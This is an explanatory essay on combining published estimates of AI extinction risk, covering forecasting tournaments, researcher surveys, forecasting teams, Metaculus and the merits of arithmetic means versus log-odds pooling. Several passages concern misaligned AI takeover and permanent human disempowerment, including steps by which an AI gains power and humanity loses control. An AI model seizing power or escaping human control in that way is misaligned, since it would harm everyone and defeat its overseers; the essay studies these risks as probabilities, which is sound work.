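# Combining published estimates of AI extinction risk into one figure

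## The published estimates and the ways to average them

An estimate of AI extinction risk is the probability someone assigns to AI systems causing the death of all or nearly all humans, or a comparable disaster. Such an event has never happened, so nobody can compute its probability from past frequencies, and every figure is a judgment. Sources include a forecasting tournament, surveys of thousands of AI researchers, small teams of experienced forecasters, and a prediction platform with a running figure that anyone with an account can influence. The central estimates range from below 1% to above 25%.

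Combining these estimates into one number by a stated rule is called pooling. The sources for pooling are published estimates that already summarise many people's answers, such as the median of a survey. A single person's guess is not a source in this sense, but one of the hundreds of answers a survey might collect. For example, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recently put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more in a video interview, which the Czech technology site SMARTmania covered in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

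### Who answered, and under what conditions

The most elaborate exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June through October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters (people with top records in earlier tournaments on short-range questions) and experts on the dangers the tournament covered. Over four stages, they made forecasts, argued about them in teams, and revised both their numbers and their written reasons.

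A tournament normally rewards accuracy, but nobody can check a forecast about 2100 until then. For questions that resolve after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and whoever predicted the others best got the best score. Participants could also win prizes for good written rationales.

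The XPT's question on AI extinction risk covered only events in which AI causes human extinction or reduces the world population below 5,000. The median probability of this by 2100 was 0.38% among the 88 superforecasters who answered and 3% among the 29 AI experts. For earlier dates, the superforecasters' figures were 0.03% by 2050 and 0.0001% by 2030. The tournament also asked about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. The superforecasters' median for a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 2.13%. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022.

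AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has instead surveyed large numbers of researchers. Katja Grace has led its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she recounts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology. The 2023 round is the one most often quoted as "what AI researchers think", and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. The team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues. The invitations went to about 18,500 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The team kept the subject vague in the invitations to avoid attracting people with strong opinions about it. After a $50 reward substantially raised the response rate in a pilot, the team offered everyone the same amount for taking part, regardless of their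 answers.

Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and the team randomly assigned three wordings of the extinction question. In the general version, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment means a lasting loss of human control over the future, with or without deaths. Grace and colleagues reported a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers to this version. The second version specified human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause, and its 661 answers had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. The third added a 100-year limit to the general wording, and its 655 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

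The same respondents also answered a broader question about how good or bad it will be for humanity in the long run if machines one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100% probability among outcomes on a scale. The worst category, "extremely bad", which gave human extinction as an example, got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and others published the peer-reviewed version of the study in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*.

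AI Impacts ran the successor survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The fullest press account is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. It received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general wording, the mean was 18.3% and the median 10%. Portfolio gives a respondent count only for the three wordings combined, which 1,489 people answered with a mean of 18.2%. Of these, 51% put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The commentator Richard Hanania reports matching quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

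Small forecasting teams provide estimates from far fewer people. Samotsvety began as a team on the forecasting platform INFER and then invited others whose records or comments had impressed its founders. In 2022, eleven members answered five questions about AI, three of which came from the FTX Foundation, a philanthropic funder. About five of the members had some AI expertise. Most had at least skimmed a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, and the group had gone through it section by section in weekly meetings. The answers went into a public post rather than a scored contest.

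The team's headline figure is a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100. A misaligned AI pursues aims its makers did not intend, and a takeover need not kill anyone. The forecast assumes that no other catastrophe strikes before AI systems can plan and act with strategic awareness. Individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The same eleven people's overall figure for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, if human-level AI arrives by 2070, was 38%. In a later forecast of this type, from 2023, nine forecasters put the risk at 30.5% by 2200.

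Metaculus is a prediction platform where anyone can open an account and forecast, and it combines the forecasts into a running figure. Users gain or lose points when a question resolves, but, as some of them have noted, nobody would be left to gain or lose points if humanity went extinct. The figure changes whenever people revise their forecasts, so it means little without a date. In March 2026 it was about 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. When Samotsvety published its 25% estimate in 2022, a reader who wondered why the two differed so much put the Metaculus figure at 2 to 2.5%.

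In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, surveyed the attendees. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The question did not name AI as the cause, so these figures cover every route to those outcomes and are harder to combine with estimates of AI risk alone.

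The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in successive waves. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The event in question is a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which includes extinction but also far smaller disasters.

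The panel estimated the probability of the catastrophe under two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's estimates for the slow and rapid scenarios, respectively, were 0.08% and 1% by 2030, 1% and 5% by 2050, and 2% and 10% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about catastrophes on this scale from any cause, and the median expert's estimate in the rapid scenario was 15% by 2100. The institute's summary doesn't include the number of respondents or an overall estimate for AI catastrophe that doesn't assume a scenario.

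Press reports of two other polls of researchers give no central estimate that could go into a pool. Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, and more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century. If "more than four in ten" means fewer than half, the median is below 10%, but the published share does not narrow it further. In Sweden, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80%, and one group thought that too little is known for any estimate.

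### The figures side by side

A dash marks a detail missing from the headline results. "Latest" means the most recent figure from that series or group, and "history" means the figure records what people thought some years ago.

| Source | Date | Respondents to the question | Event | Horizon | Condition | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | June–Oct 2022 (history) | 88 | Extinction from AI, fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2100 | None | 0.38% | – |
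| XPT AI experts | June–Oct 2022 (history) | 29 | Same | 2100 | None | 3% | – |
| Samotsvety | 2022 (history) | 11 | Misaligned AI takeover | 2100 | No catastrophe before strategically aware AI | None; log-odds pool 25% | – |
| AI Impacts, general wording | Oct 2023 (history) | 1,321 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | None | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| Nine forecasters | 2023 (history) | 9 | Risk from AI | 2200 | – | Headline figure 30.5% | – |
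| AI Impacts, general wording | Dec 2024 (latest) | Part of 1,489 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | None | None | 10% | 18.3% |
| Summit on Existential Security | Feb 2026 (latest) | 59 | Extinction or disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | None | 25% | 34% |
| Metaculus | March 2026 (latest) | – | Extinction or near-extinction from AI | 2100 | None | Platform figure about 3% | – |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | May–June 2026 (latest) | – | AI catastrophe, more than 10% of people die | 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | 2% | – |
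| LEAP experts, rapid progress | May–June 2026 (latest) | – | Same | 2100 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | 10% | – |

The rows differ in event, horizon and condition, so their percentages do not all measure the same thing. They also differ in date. The XPT and Samotsvety figures predate ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. The AI Impacts figure of 10% is the latest in its series and was published recently, but the survey answers behind it were 21 months old at publication. Only the Summit, Metaculus and LEAP rows record opinion from 2026, and of these only the Metaculus row concerns extinction or near-extinction from AI without assuming a particular scenario.

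### Three averages

Nearly every figure in the table is already an average of some kind, and combining them requires averaging again. Three averaging rules come up repeatedly. Two invented estimates, 1% and 20%, show how each works.

The median is the middle value when the values are sorted. With an even number of values, it is usually the point halfway between the middle two, so the median of 1% and 20% is 10.5%. In a longer list, the median doesn't depend on how far away the extremes are, so a respondent who moves from 30% to 95% doesn't change a median of 10%. It can still jump, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Between AI Impacts' 2023 and 2024 surveys, the median on the general wording doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across the three wordings in 2024, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If a few in every hundred had answered 5% instead,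 the median would probably have been lower, so the doubling may reflect quite a small shift in opinion.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by their number. For the two invented estimates it is (1% + 20%) / 2 = 10.5%, the same as the median, as it always is with two values. With three or more, the mean and median usually differ, and high estimates dominate the mean. Because no probability falls below zero, a tiny estimate can lower the mean very little, while an estimate of 90% can raise it a lot. This is why the 2023 survey has a mean more than three times its median. The arithmetic mean is also the chance of the event for a person who picks one of the estimates at random and assumes it is right.

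The log-odds pool works on odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 1% is odds of 1 to 99 and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. One takes the logarithm of each, averages the logarithms, and turns the result back into a probability:

log-odds of p = ln( p / (1 − p) )

pool = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where L is the average of the log-odds

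For the invented pair, the log-odds are −4.60 and −1.39. Their average is −2.99, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 19.9, or a probability of 4.8%. A quicker way to get the same odds is to multiply the two original odds, 1/99 × 1/4 = 1/396, and take the square root, which is why the rule is also called the geometric mean of odds. With n estimates, one takes the nth root of the product.

The same two estimates give 10.5% with the arithmetic mean and 4.8% with the log-odds pool. The results differ because the log-odds pool measures the distance between opinions by the ratio of their odds, so it depends heavily on how low a low estimate is. If the 1% estimate drops to 0.1%, the arithmetic mean falls only to 10.05%, while the log-odds pool falls to 1.6%. This matters for the sources in the table because the XPT superforecasters' estimate is well below 1%.

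Each rule has a mathematical advantage. If both sources agree that new evidence should double the odds, the log-odds pool gives the same result whether they update before or after pooling, because doubling every odds figure doubles their geometric mean. The arithmetic mean gives 17.7% if they update first and 19.0% if they pool first. Its advantage is that the averages of separate risks add up to the average of their total. Suppose both invented sources assign a further 1% to extinction from all other causes, with no overlap. The arithmetic means of the two parts, 10.5% and 1%, add up to the mean of the totals, 11.5%. The log-odds pools of the parts add up to 5.8%, but the pool of the totals is 6.9%. This makes the log-odds pool inconvenient for anyone who wants to compare AI's share with the whole, as the Metaculus figures allow.

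The log-odds pool also cannot include an estimate of exactly zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and a single estimate close enough to zero greatly lowers the result. No estimate in the table is zero, but seven XPT participants put AI extinction by 2100 at exactly 0%. Even without them, the answers ranged from about 0.0001% at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. A log-odds pool of the individual answers would have to drop the zeros or replace them with some small number, and the choice of number would affect the result.

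Samotsvety did apply this rule to individual answers. As a precaution, it first dropped the highest and lowest of its eleven forecasts, 91.5% and 3%, and then took the geometric mean of the odds of the other nine. The 25% in the table is therefore neither a median nor an arithmetic mean, and nobody can convert it into either without the eleven answers. The XPT headline figures are medians. The AI Impacts surveys and the Summit survey give both a median and a mean, so anyone combining the sources has to choose between them before pooling. In the 2023 researcher survey, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%.

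## The case for one figure, and the attempts to produce it

Anyone who has to act on estimates as far apart as 0.38% and 25% must either pick one or combine several. The basic argument for combining them is that different sources make different mistakes, which partly cancel when averaged. Suppose four estimates are each typically 10 percentage points away from the figure the evidence supports. If their errors are independent, their arithmetic mean is typically only 5 points away, because averaging divides the typical error by the square root of the number of estimates. Averaging does not reduce an error that all four share.

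A weaker guarantee holds even when the errors are not independent. Forecasters often score a probability by its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The invented estimates of 1% and 20% used earlier have a mean of 10.5%. If the event does not happen, the two estimates score 0.020 on average and their mean scores 0.011. If it does happen, they score 0.810 on average and their mean scores 0.801. The mean does better in both cases, as it does for any set of estimates that are not all equal. Someone who can tell which source is best should use it, but anyone else should expect a better score from the mean than from a source picked at random.

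Picking one source also discards the evidence in the others. Michael Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, complained about this in *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), a collection of estimates of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. He wrote that people kept citing one informal survey from 2008, which reportedly had 13 participants. He thought it had influenced major decisions, including his own choice of career. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, found the same habit across the field, where researchers often cite poorly made estimates although sounder ones exist.

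The AI Impacts survey has been the favoured source for AI. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked an online forum for other recent surveys to compare with the survey's 5% figure (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025). Katja Grace, whose team runs the survey, replied that the next round should be out soon. It appeared 14 months later.

Spending decisions create the most direct need for a number. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works. If spending scales in proportion to the risk, the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% would justify about 2% of GDP a year, and the 16.2%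 mean of the 2023 researcher survey would justify 81%, which no country could spend. Jones therefore uses a fuller model, in which spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Jones cites survey means above 10% to show that experts take the risk seriously, but grants that the risk is uncertain.

Still, some decisions would be the same across most of the published range. In an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Jones says that even a 1% probability is enough to justify economically large action. If nearly all the published estimates are above 1%, a government deciding only whether to act gains little from combining them. A combined figure matters more for deciding how much to spend.

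The remaining argument for merging is that other people can check a stated rule. A reader who reads several sources and settles on "about 10%" has also averaged them, but with weights nobody else can see. If the rule is public, a critic can change one weight or swap the mean for the median and see how much the result changes. This helps only if the inputs deserve some trust, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that they don't.

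### Lists that stop short of an average

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a figure that combines estimates from a tournament, a survey, a forecasting team and a platform by a stated rule. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method even for calculating an individual "p(doom)", the informal name for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Several people have put the estimates side by side, though. The campaign group PauseAI, for example, lists the XPT figures and the mean of a researcher survey on a web page next to the personal guesses of well-known people. The group warns that the definitions differ and that many of the estimates have no stated time horizon, and it does not average them.

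Economists have already used this kind of list as an input. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth from AI. It illustrates its scenarios with values from PauseAI's page. For context, it also cites Metaculus, the 10–25% that heads of AI companies have mentioned in interviews, and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about one in six from all causes, including about 10 percentage points from AI. The paper provides a range of possible inputs but no rule for choosing among them.

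Aird's database is a more careful list. It covers every kind of existential risk, and Aird set it up so that anyone could suggest additions. He hoped that readers would anchor less on any single estimate if they saw both low and high ones. He also provided a blank copy of the questions, so that people could write down their own answers before seeing anyone else's.

In a later set of slides, *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*, Aird went further and outlined how to turn such a list into an average. The steps were:

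1. Collect all the relevant estimates and sort them into categories.
2. Extrapolate them to a small number of common questions, such as the yearly probability of a nuclear conflict, with the assumptions in the open.
3. Perhaps give them weights, since equal weight flatters the poor ones.
4. Show several averages and measures of spread, because the arithmetic mean alone is not enough.

The second step, moving an estimate from one horizon to another, is the hardest. The simplest way is to assume the same risk every year, but this can be badly wrong. The XPT superforecasters, for example, evidently expected most of the risk to come after 2050. At a constant yearly rate, their 0.03% by 2050 would grow to about 0.08% by 2100, less than a quarter of the figure they gave for that date.

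Aird was unsure about the project and listed objections to it. The estimates may be noisy or biased, in which case averaging them would keep the error and make it harder to see. Some estimates are not independent, so their agreement can look like stronger evidence than it is. People may anchor on a published average and repeat it in later surveys. He also suspected that disagreements about what to work on are often not about the level of risk.

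He built the improved version for nuclear risk only. In a later comment on his original post, he offered to help, and possibly pay, anyone who would do the same for the general database. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, where an earlier version of the collection began, is more cautious. *Key concepts*, CSER's guide to its own database, recommends against combining estimates without carefully reviewing how they might interact, since they come from different methods and serve different purposes. The database therefore has no merged figure for AI, although its coverage is the widest of any attempt.

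### Averages within one kind of source

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, committed to a rule in advance. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, he opened a market called *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?* It would resolve to the mean of all surveys held during 2025, weighted by sample size. A survey counted only if it asked specifically about extinction caused by AI and had no major methodological problems, which participants would judge by discussion or a vote in the comments. Traders were therefore betting on what researchers would answer, and had no reason to factor in their own views on extinction. The market price was 20% in April 2025, according to Manifold.

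Gao had said that he might question some people at a conference himself if no survey looked likely, and he did so at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. His 21 respondents gave a mean of 18.7% and a median of 10%. In January 2026 he announced that he would resolve the market with this poll unless someone pointed him to another survey within a few weeks. The market was still open in early February, at 19%. With his poll as the only source to average, his rule would settle the market at 18.7%.

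With only 21 people, sampling error alone makes that figure very imprecise. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that answers to the general wording of the 2023 AI Impacts survey had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If opinions at ICLR were similarly spread out, the 95% range around Gao's mean would run from about 8% to 29%, even if he had picked his respondents at random. The large AI Impacts survey from December 2024 could not be used, because it fell outside the year and came out too late. If it had been included, Gao's 21 answers, pooled with its 1,489, would have moved the combined mean by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

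Gao also had not specified which average he would take from each survey. His description gave the current value as 5–10%, and a commenter pointed out that these were medians. Gao later ruled that he would use means, arguing that a weighted mean of medians would be odd. The apparent steep rise in concern, from 5–10% at the opening to 18.7% at the close, therefore compares medians with a mean. The median in Gao's own poll was 10%, the top of the opening range.

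A poll cited in a similar Manifold market, on the median among machine-learning researchers, involved the same confusion and an additional one. Fifty-eight people in an AI safety channel at the 2023 NeurIPS conference had each chosen a band of 20 percentage points, and someone averaged the midpoints to get 32%. Roughly half had chosen the lowest band, 0–20%, and so counted as 10% each. The person who calculated the average suspected that most of them really meant something close to zero. If all of them did, the mean would drop to about 27%. The median, which the market was about, would be somewhere near 20% or lower.

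Another shortcut is to build the missing estimate from several questions on one platform. In September 2020, a contributor to a forecasting thread on LessWrong, an online forum, did this with Metaculus forecasts from 2019. The Metaculus community put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 9.7%, and the chance that it would kill more than 95% at 7.3%. Since the figure fell so little between the two thresholds, the contributor guessed 6% for AI killing everyone. The forecasts for biological risks and nuclear war fell much more between the thresholds, and the contributor guessed 0.4% and 1% for these, respectively. The contributor then combined the three as independent causes, for a total of about 7.3%.

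The weak point is the extrapolation from 95% of people to all of them. One reader calculated that it implies an AI disaster on this scale is four or five times as likely to kill everyone as to leave any survivors. Metaculus had a separate question on human extinction, with a forecast of only 2% by 2100. The contributor found the two estimates hard to reconcile and kept the higher one. Using the 2% forecast would have made the total less than a third as large. The contributor warned readers not to treat the result as Metaculus's own forecast. The result draws on no tournament, survey or team.

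### One survey, four results

The attempt that caused the most argument was *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, entered in a 2022 contest by a health economist who writes online as Froolow. The Future Fund, a grant-maker, had offered prizes for essays that would change its mind about AI. The fund's central estimate of the chance of catastrophe, once human-level AI exists, was 15%, and it gave 3% as an example of a figure low enough to change its direction. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gave a headline estimate of 1.6%.

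Froolow started from a model by Joe Carlsmith, whose report Samotsvety also used. The model splits the path to catastrophe into steps that must all happen. Froolow asked 42 people from the community concerned with AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts, for the probability of each step given the ones before it. Their average answers were 97.2% that there will be strong incentives to build advanced AI, 72.8% that safe systems will be harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, 62.5% that nobody will deliberately give the AI a catastrophic task, 85.1% that it will meet situations that give it the power to do great damage, 57.0% that the damage will grow until humanity loses control for good, and 87.2% that this would count as an existential catastrophe. Multiplied together, they give 18.7%:

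0.972 × 0.728 × 0.625 × 0.851 × 0.570 × 0.872 = 0.187

When Froolow asked the same people directly for the overall risk, they averaged 23.2%, so the two ways of asking roughly agree.

Froolow then applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had devised to study why humanity sees no alien civilisations. For each of the six steps, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplies the six answers, and repeats the whole process 5,000 times. Many of the products are very low, because a single low answer is enough to make the product low. For example, four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% give 1.3%. About half of the simulated products were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or higher. The 1.6% figure is the geometric mean of the odds of all 5,000 products.

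Critics accepted the simulation's output but argued that the headline figure should have been its arithmetic mean, 9.7%. Froolow interprets each product as the risk in one possible world and says that nobody knows which world is real. If so, the ordinary rules of probability require the arithmetic mean. For example, if a coin toss decides whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%, the chance of catastrophe before the toss is about 10%. Pooling the log-odds of the two risks gives 1.6%, and someone who bet on catastrophe at those odds over many such tosses would win far more often than 1.6% of the time.

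One commenter defended the geometric mean as the rule that has done best on complex forecasting questions, and said that one alarmed expert in a group of ten can keep the arithmetic mean at or above a tenth of that expert's estimate. These are good reasons to use the geometric mean when several people with their own information judge the same event, but they don't apply to a list of possible worlds. The critics are therefore right about the 1.6%, at least as a figure to bet on. Froolow partly conceded this, admitting that one could dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, but wanted readers to look at the whole distribution instead.

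The same commenter thought the real problem was that the simulation drew each step independently. People who are pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the next, and the simulation loses this link by taking each step from a different person. The commenter would have kept each respondent's answers together and pooled the resulting 42 overall estimates.

When draws are independent, the mean of the products should equal the product of the means, so the simulation should have averaged close to 18.7%, about twice the critics' 9.7%. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the six step averages are not arithmetic means. Froolow changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% so that all of them could be converted to odds, and a geometric mean of odds is higher than the arithmetic mean when most of the answers are high. If so, the choice of average first raised the result to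 18.7% and then lowered it to 1.6%.

Froolow also acknowledged that some questions were ambiguous, that respondents disagreed about whether to assume no other disaster comes first, and that the essay covers only the risk from out-of-control AI. The bigger limit for merging sources is that all four figures, from 1.6% to 23.2%, come from one small survey of people already interested in the danger.

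### Averages of things other than forecasts

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff avoided opinions about AI as far as he could. He took several reference classes, which are sets of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble, looked up how often the equivalent of extinction followed in each, and averaged the results. One class is the appearance of a much more intelligent species. Others include earlier inventions that looked threatening, alleged extinction threats such as asteroids, and products with dangerous defects.

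Even these historical rates depend on judgment. About half of the large animal species died out shortly after humans arrived, which suggests a 50% extinction rate when a more intelligent species arrives. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so dividing the rate by eight gives 6.25%. Counting all 450 or so primate species instead gives 0.11%, and he included all three rates.

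He then weighted the classes equally by default, with less weight for those that largely repeated each other, and changed these weights where he found the intuitive case for a class strong enough. He gave the most weight to the cleverer species, followed by the known extinction threats. For human extinction within 50 years of superhuman AI, the weighted arithmetic mean is 3.75% and the weighted geometric mean of the odds is 0.032%, less than a hundredth as large. In his summary, he rounds these to 4% and 0.03% and presents them as the risk by 2070.

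The gap is so large because the classes differ by several orders of magnitude. The arithmetic mean is 6.7% for the cleverer-species class and 0.005% for the class of known extinction threats. Freitas-Groff published the spreadsheet and invited readers to change the weights. He calls the result a rough starting point that people should adjust with other arguments. His estimate uses none of the four kinds of source, though a forecaster could use these base rates as one input to a personal estimate.

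The most recent candidate for a merged figure was produced unintentionally. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question in its general wording, five times at each available setting. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

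The models were trained on huge amounts of human writing, probably including the published surveys, and Kauk thinks it plausible that their answers reflect an average of what people have written, modified by the companies' later training. References to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like appeared in 18% of their explanations. If Kauk is right, the result is a kind of pool, and it may draw on all four kinds of source. But nobody can list its inputs or state its weights, so it lacks the main advantage of a rule, and adding the 10% to a pool of published estimates would probably count some of them twice. The result also depends on which models are used. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest.

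## The case for a range, or for no number

Averaging cancels errors, so it can improve estimates only if they contain some information. Some critics doubt that estimates of AI extinction risk contain any, and would keep them out of policy. Others would use an aggregate but don't trust any of the existing ones. Still others want to show the full range of estimates without a central value.

### Probabilities without a method

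Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue for using no number in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they published in 2024 and reissued in autumn 2026. They object to governments acting on this kind of forecast, not to forecasting in general, and Narayanan himself advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its LEAP panel. In their view, a government that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes those people an explanation that doesn't rest on beliefs they could reasonably reject. A figure of 10% doesn't help unless the forecaster can explain where it came from.

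Most risk estimates come from past frequencies. An insurer looks at the accidents of similar drivers, and using a different set of drivers might change its estimate by 20%. Nothing like AI extinction has happened, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff's base rates, which varied enormously between classes of past events, support their view somewhat.

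A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit by extrapolating from thousands of recorded small impacts. Physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and how governments will handle it.

That leaves personal judgment, which people might accept without explanation from someone with an excellent record. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. Both receive a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. If they forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities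 spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score. If they instead forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, about 1,000 of them on events with a probability below 1%. That is still far more than anyone will make on questions resembling AI extinction.

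If none of the estimates has a sound basis, their average doesn't have one either. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasters share an upward bias, which averaging would not remove. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring may add to the bias, because it infinitely penalizes anyone who put 0% on an event that happens, but barely penalizes anyone who put 1% on a one-in-a-million event that doesn't. An unsure forecaster is therefore safer guessing too high than too low. This applies to Metaculus, which uses logarithmic scoring, but not to the XPT's long-range questions, which used reciprocal scoring.

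One reader of the essay argued that AI risk has no natural baseline, which better forecasting would not fix. For asteroids, the baseline is the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes. AI has no equivalent because people build it, and companies already work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. In practice, as a commenter on Hanania's article pointed out, some low forecasts probably assume that governments will restrict AI, so it would be a mistake to cite them as a reason not to restrict it.

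Molly Hickman, then a product manager at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). Her best example of a useful forecast without a clear reference class is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Metaculus forecast for an invasion before 2023 stood at 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while respected publications were still running articles that predicted no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. A crowd can evidently follow the evidence on an unusual event, but the invasion made it possible to check these forecasts within 11 weeks, and a forecast of AI extinction can't be checked this way.

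Hickman's point about change over time is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that a repeat of the XPT might give different numbers, and she answers that tracking such changes is part of the purpose. Even if a survey's estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, repeating the survey can show whether concern is growing, provided the wording and the kind of respondent stay the same.

### What a refusal commits one to

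Hickman also replies that people who decline to state a probability still have a model of the future and act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase extinction risk, and they want policies that suit a range of estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean. Narayanan and Kapoor gave one hint when Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with an estimate of 15%. They commented that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which would put an optimist's figure at around 0.015%, one twenty-fifth of the XPT superforecasters' median.

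Critics of the numbers also tend to rank them, which amounts to giving one source more weight than another. *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who thinks predictions vary so much "because we are clueless". She still thinks the XPT superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than the nine forecasters who gave 30.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise prefer the superforecasters to the AI experts, if anyone has to rely on either.

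A government's policy decisions can imply a bound on the extinction risk it assumes, even if it has never named a figure. Jones values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000, which implies $10 million for avoiding a certain death. Suppose a policy costs $1,000 per person and would remove a tenth of the extinction risk. Its benefit to each person is a tenth of the risk multiplied by $10 million, which exceeds the cost if the risk is above 0.1%. A government that accepts these assumptions but rejects the policy as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.1%.

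But this gives only an upper limit, since the government's estimate could be anywhere from zero to 0.1%. Another government might reject the same policy despite a much higher estimate, because it doubts that the policy would remove a tenth of the risk. Decisions therefore imply a threshold, and people can often tell whether they think the risk is above or below it without having a precise number in mind.

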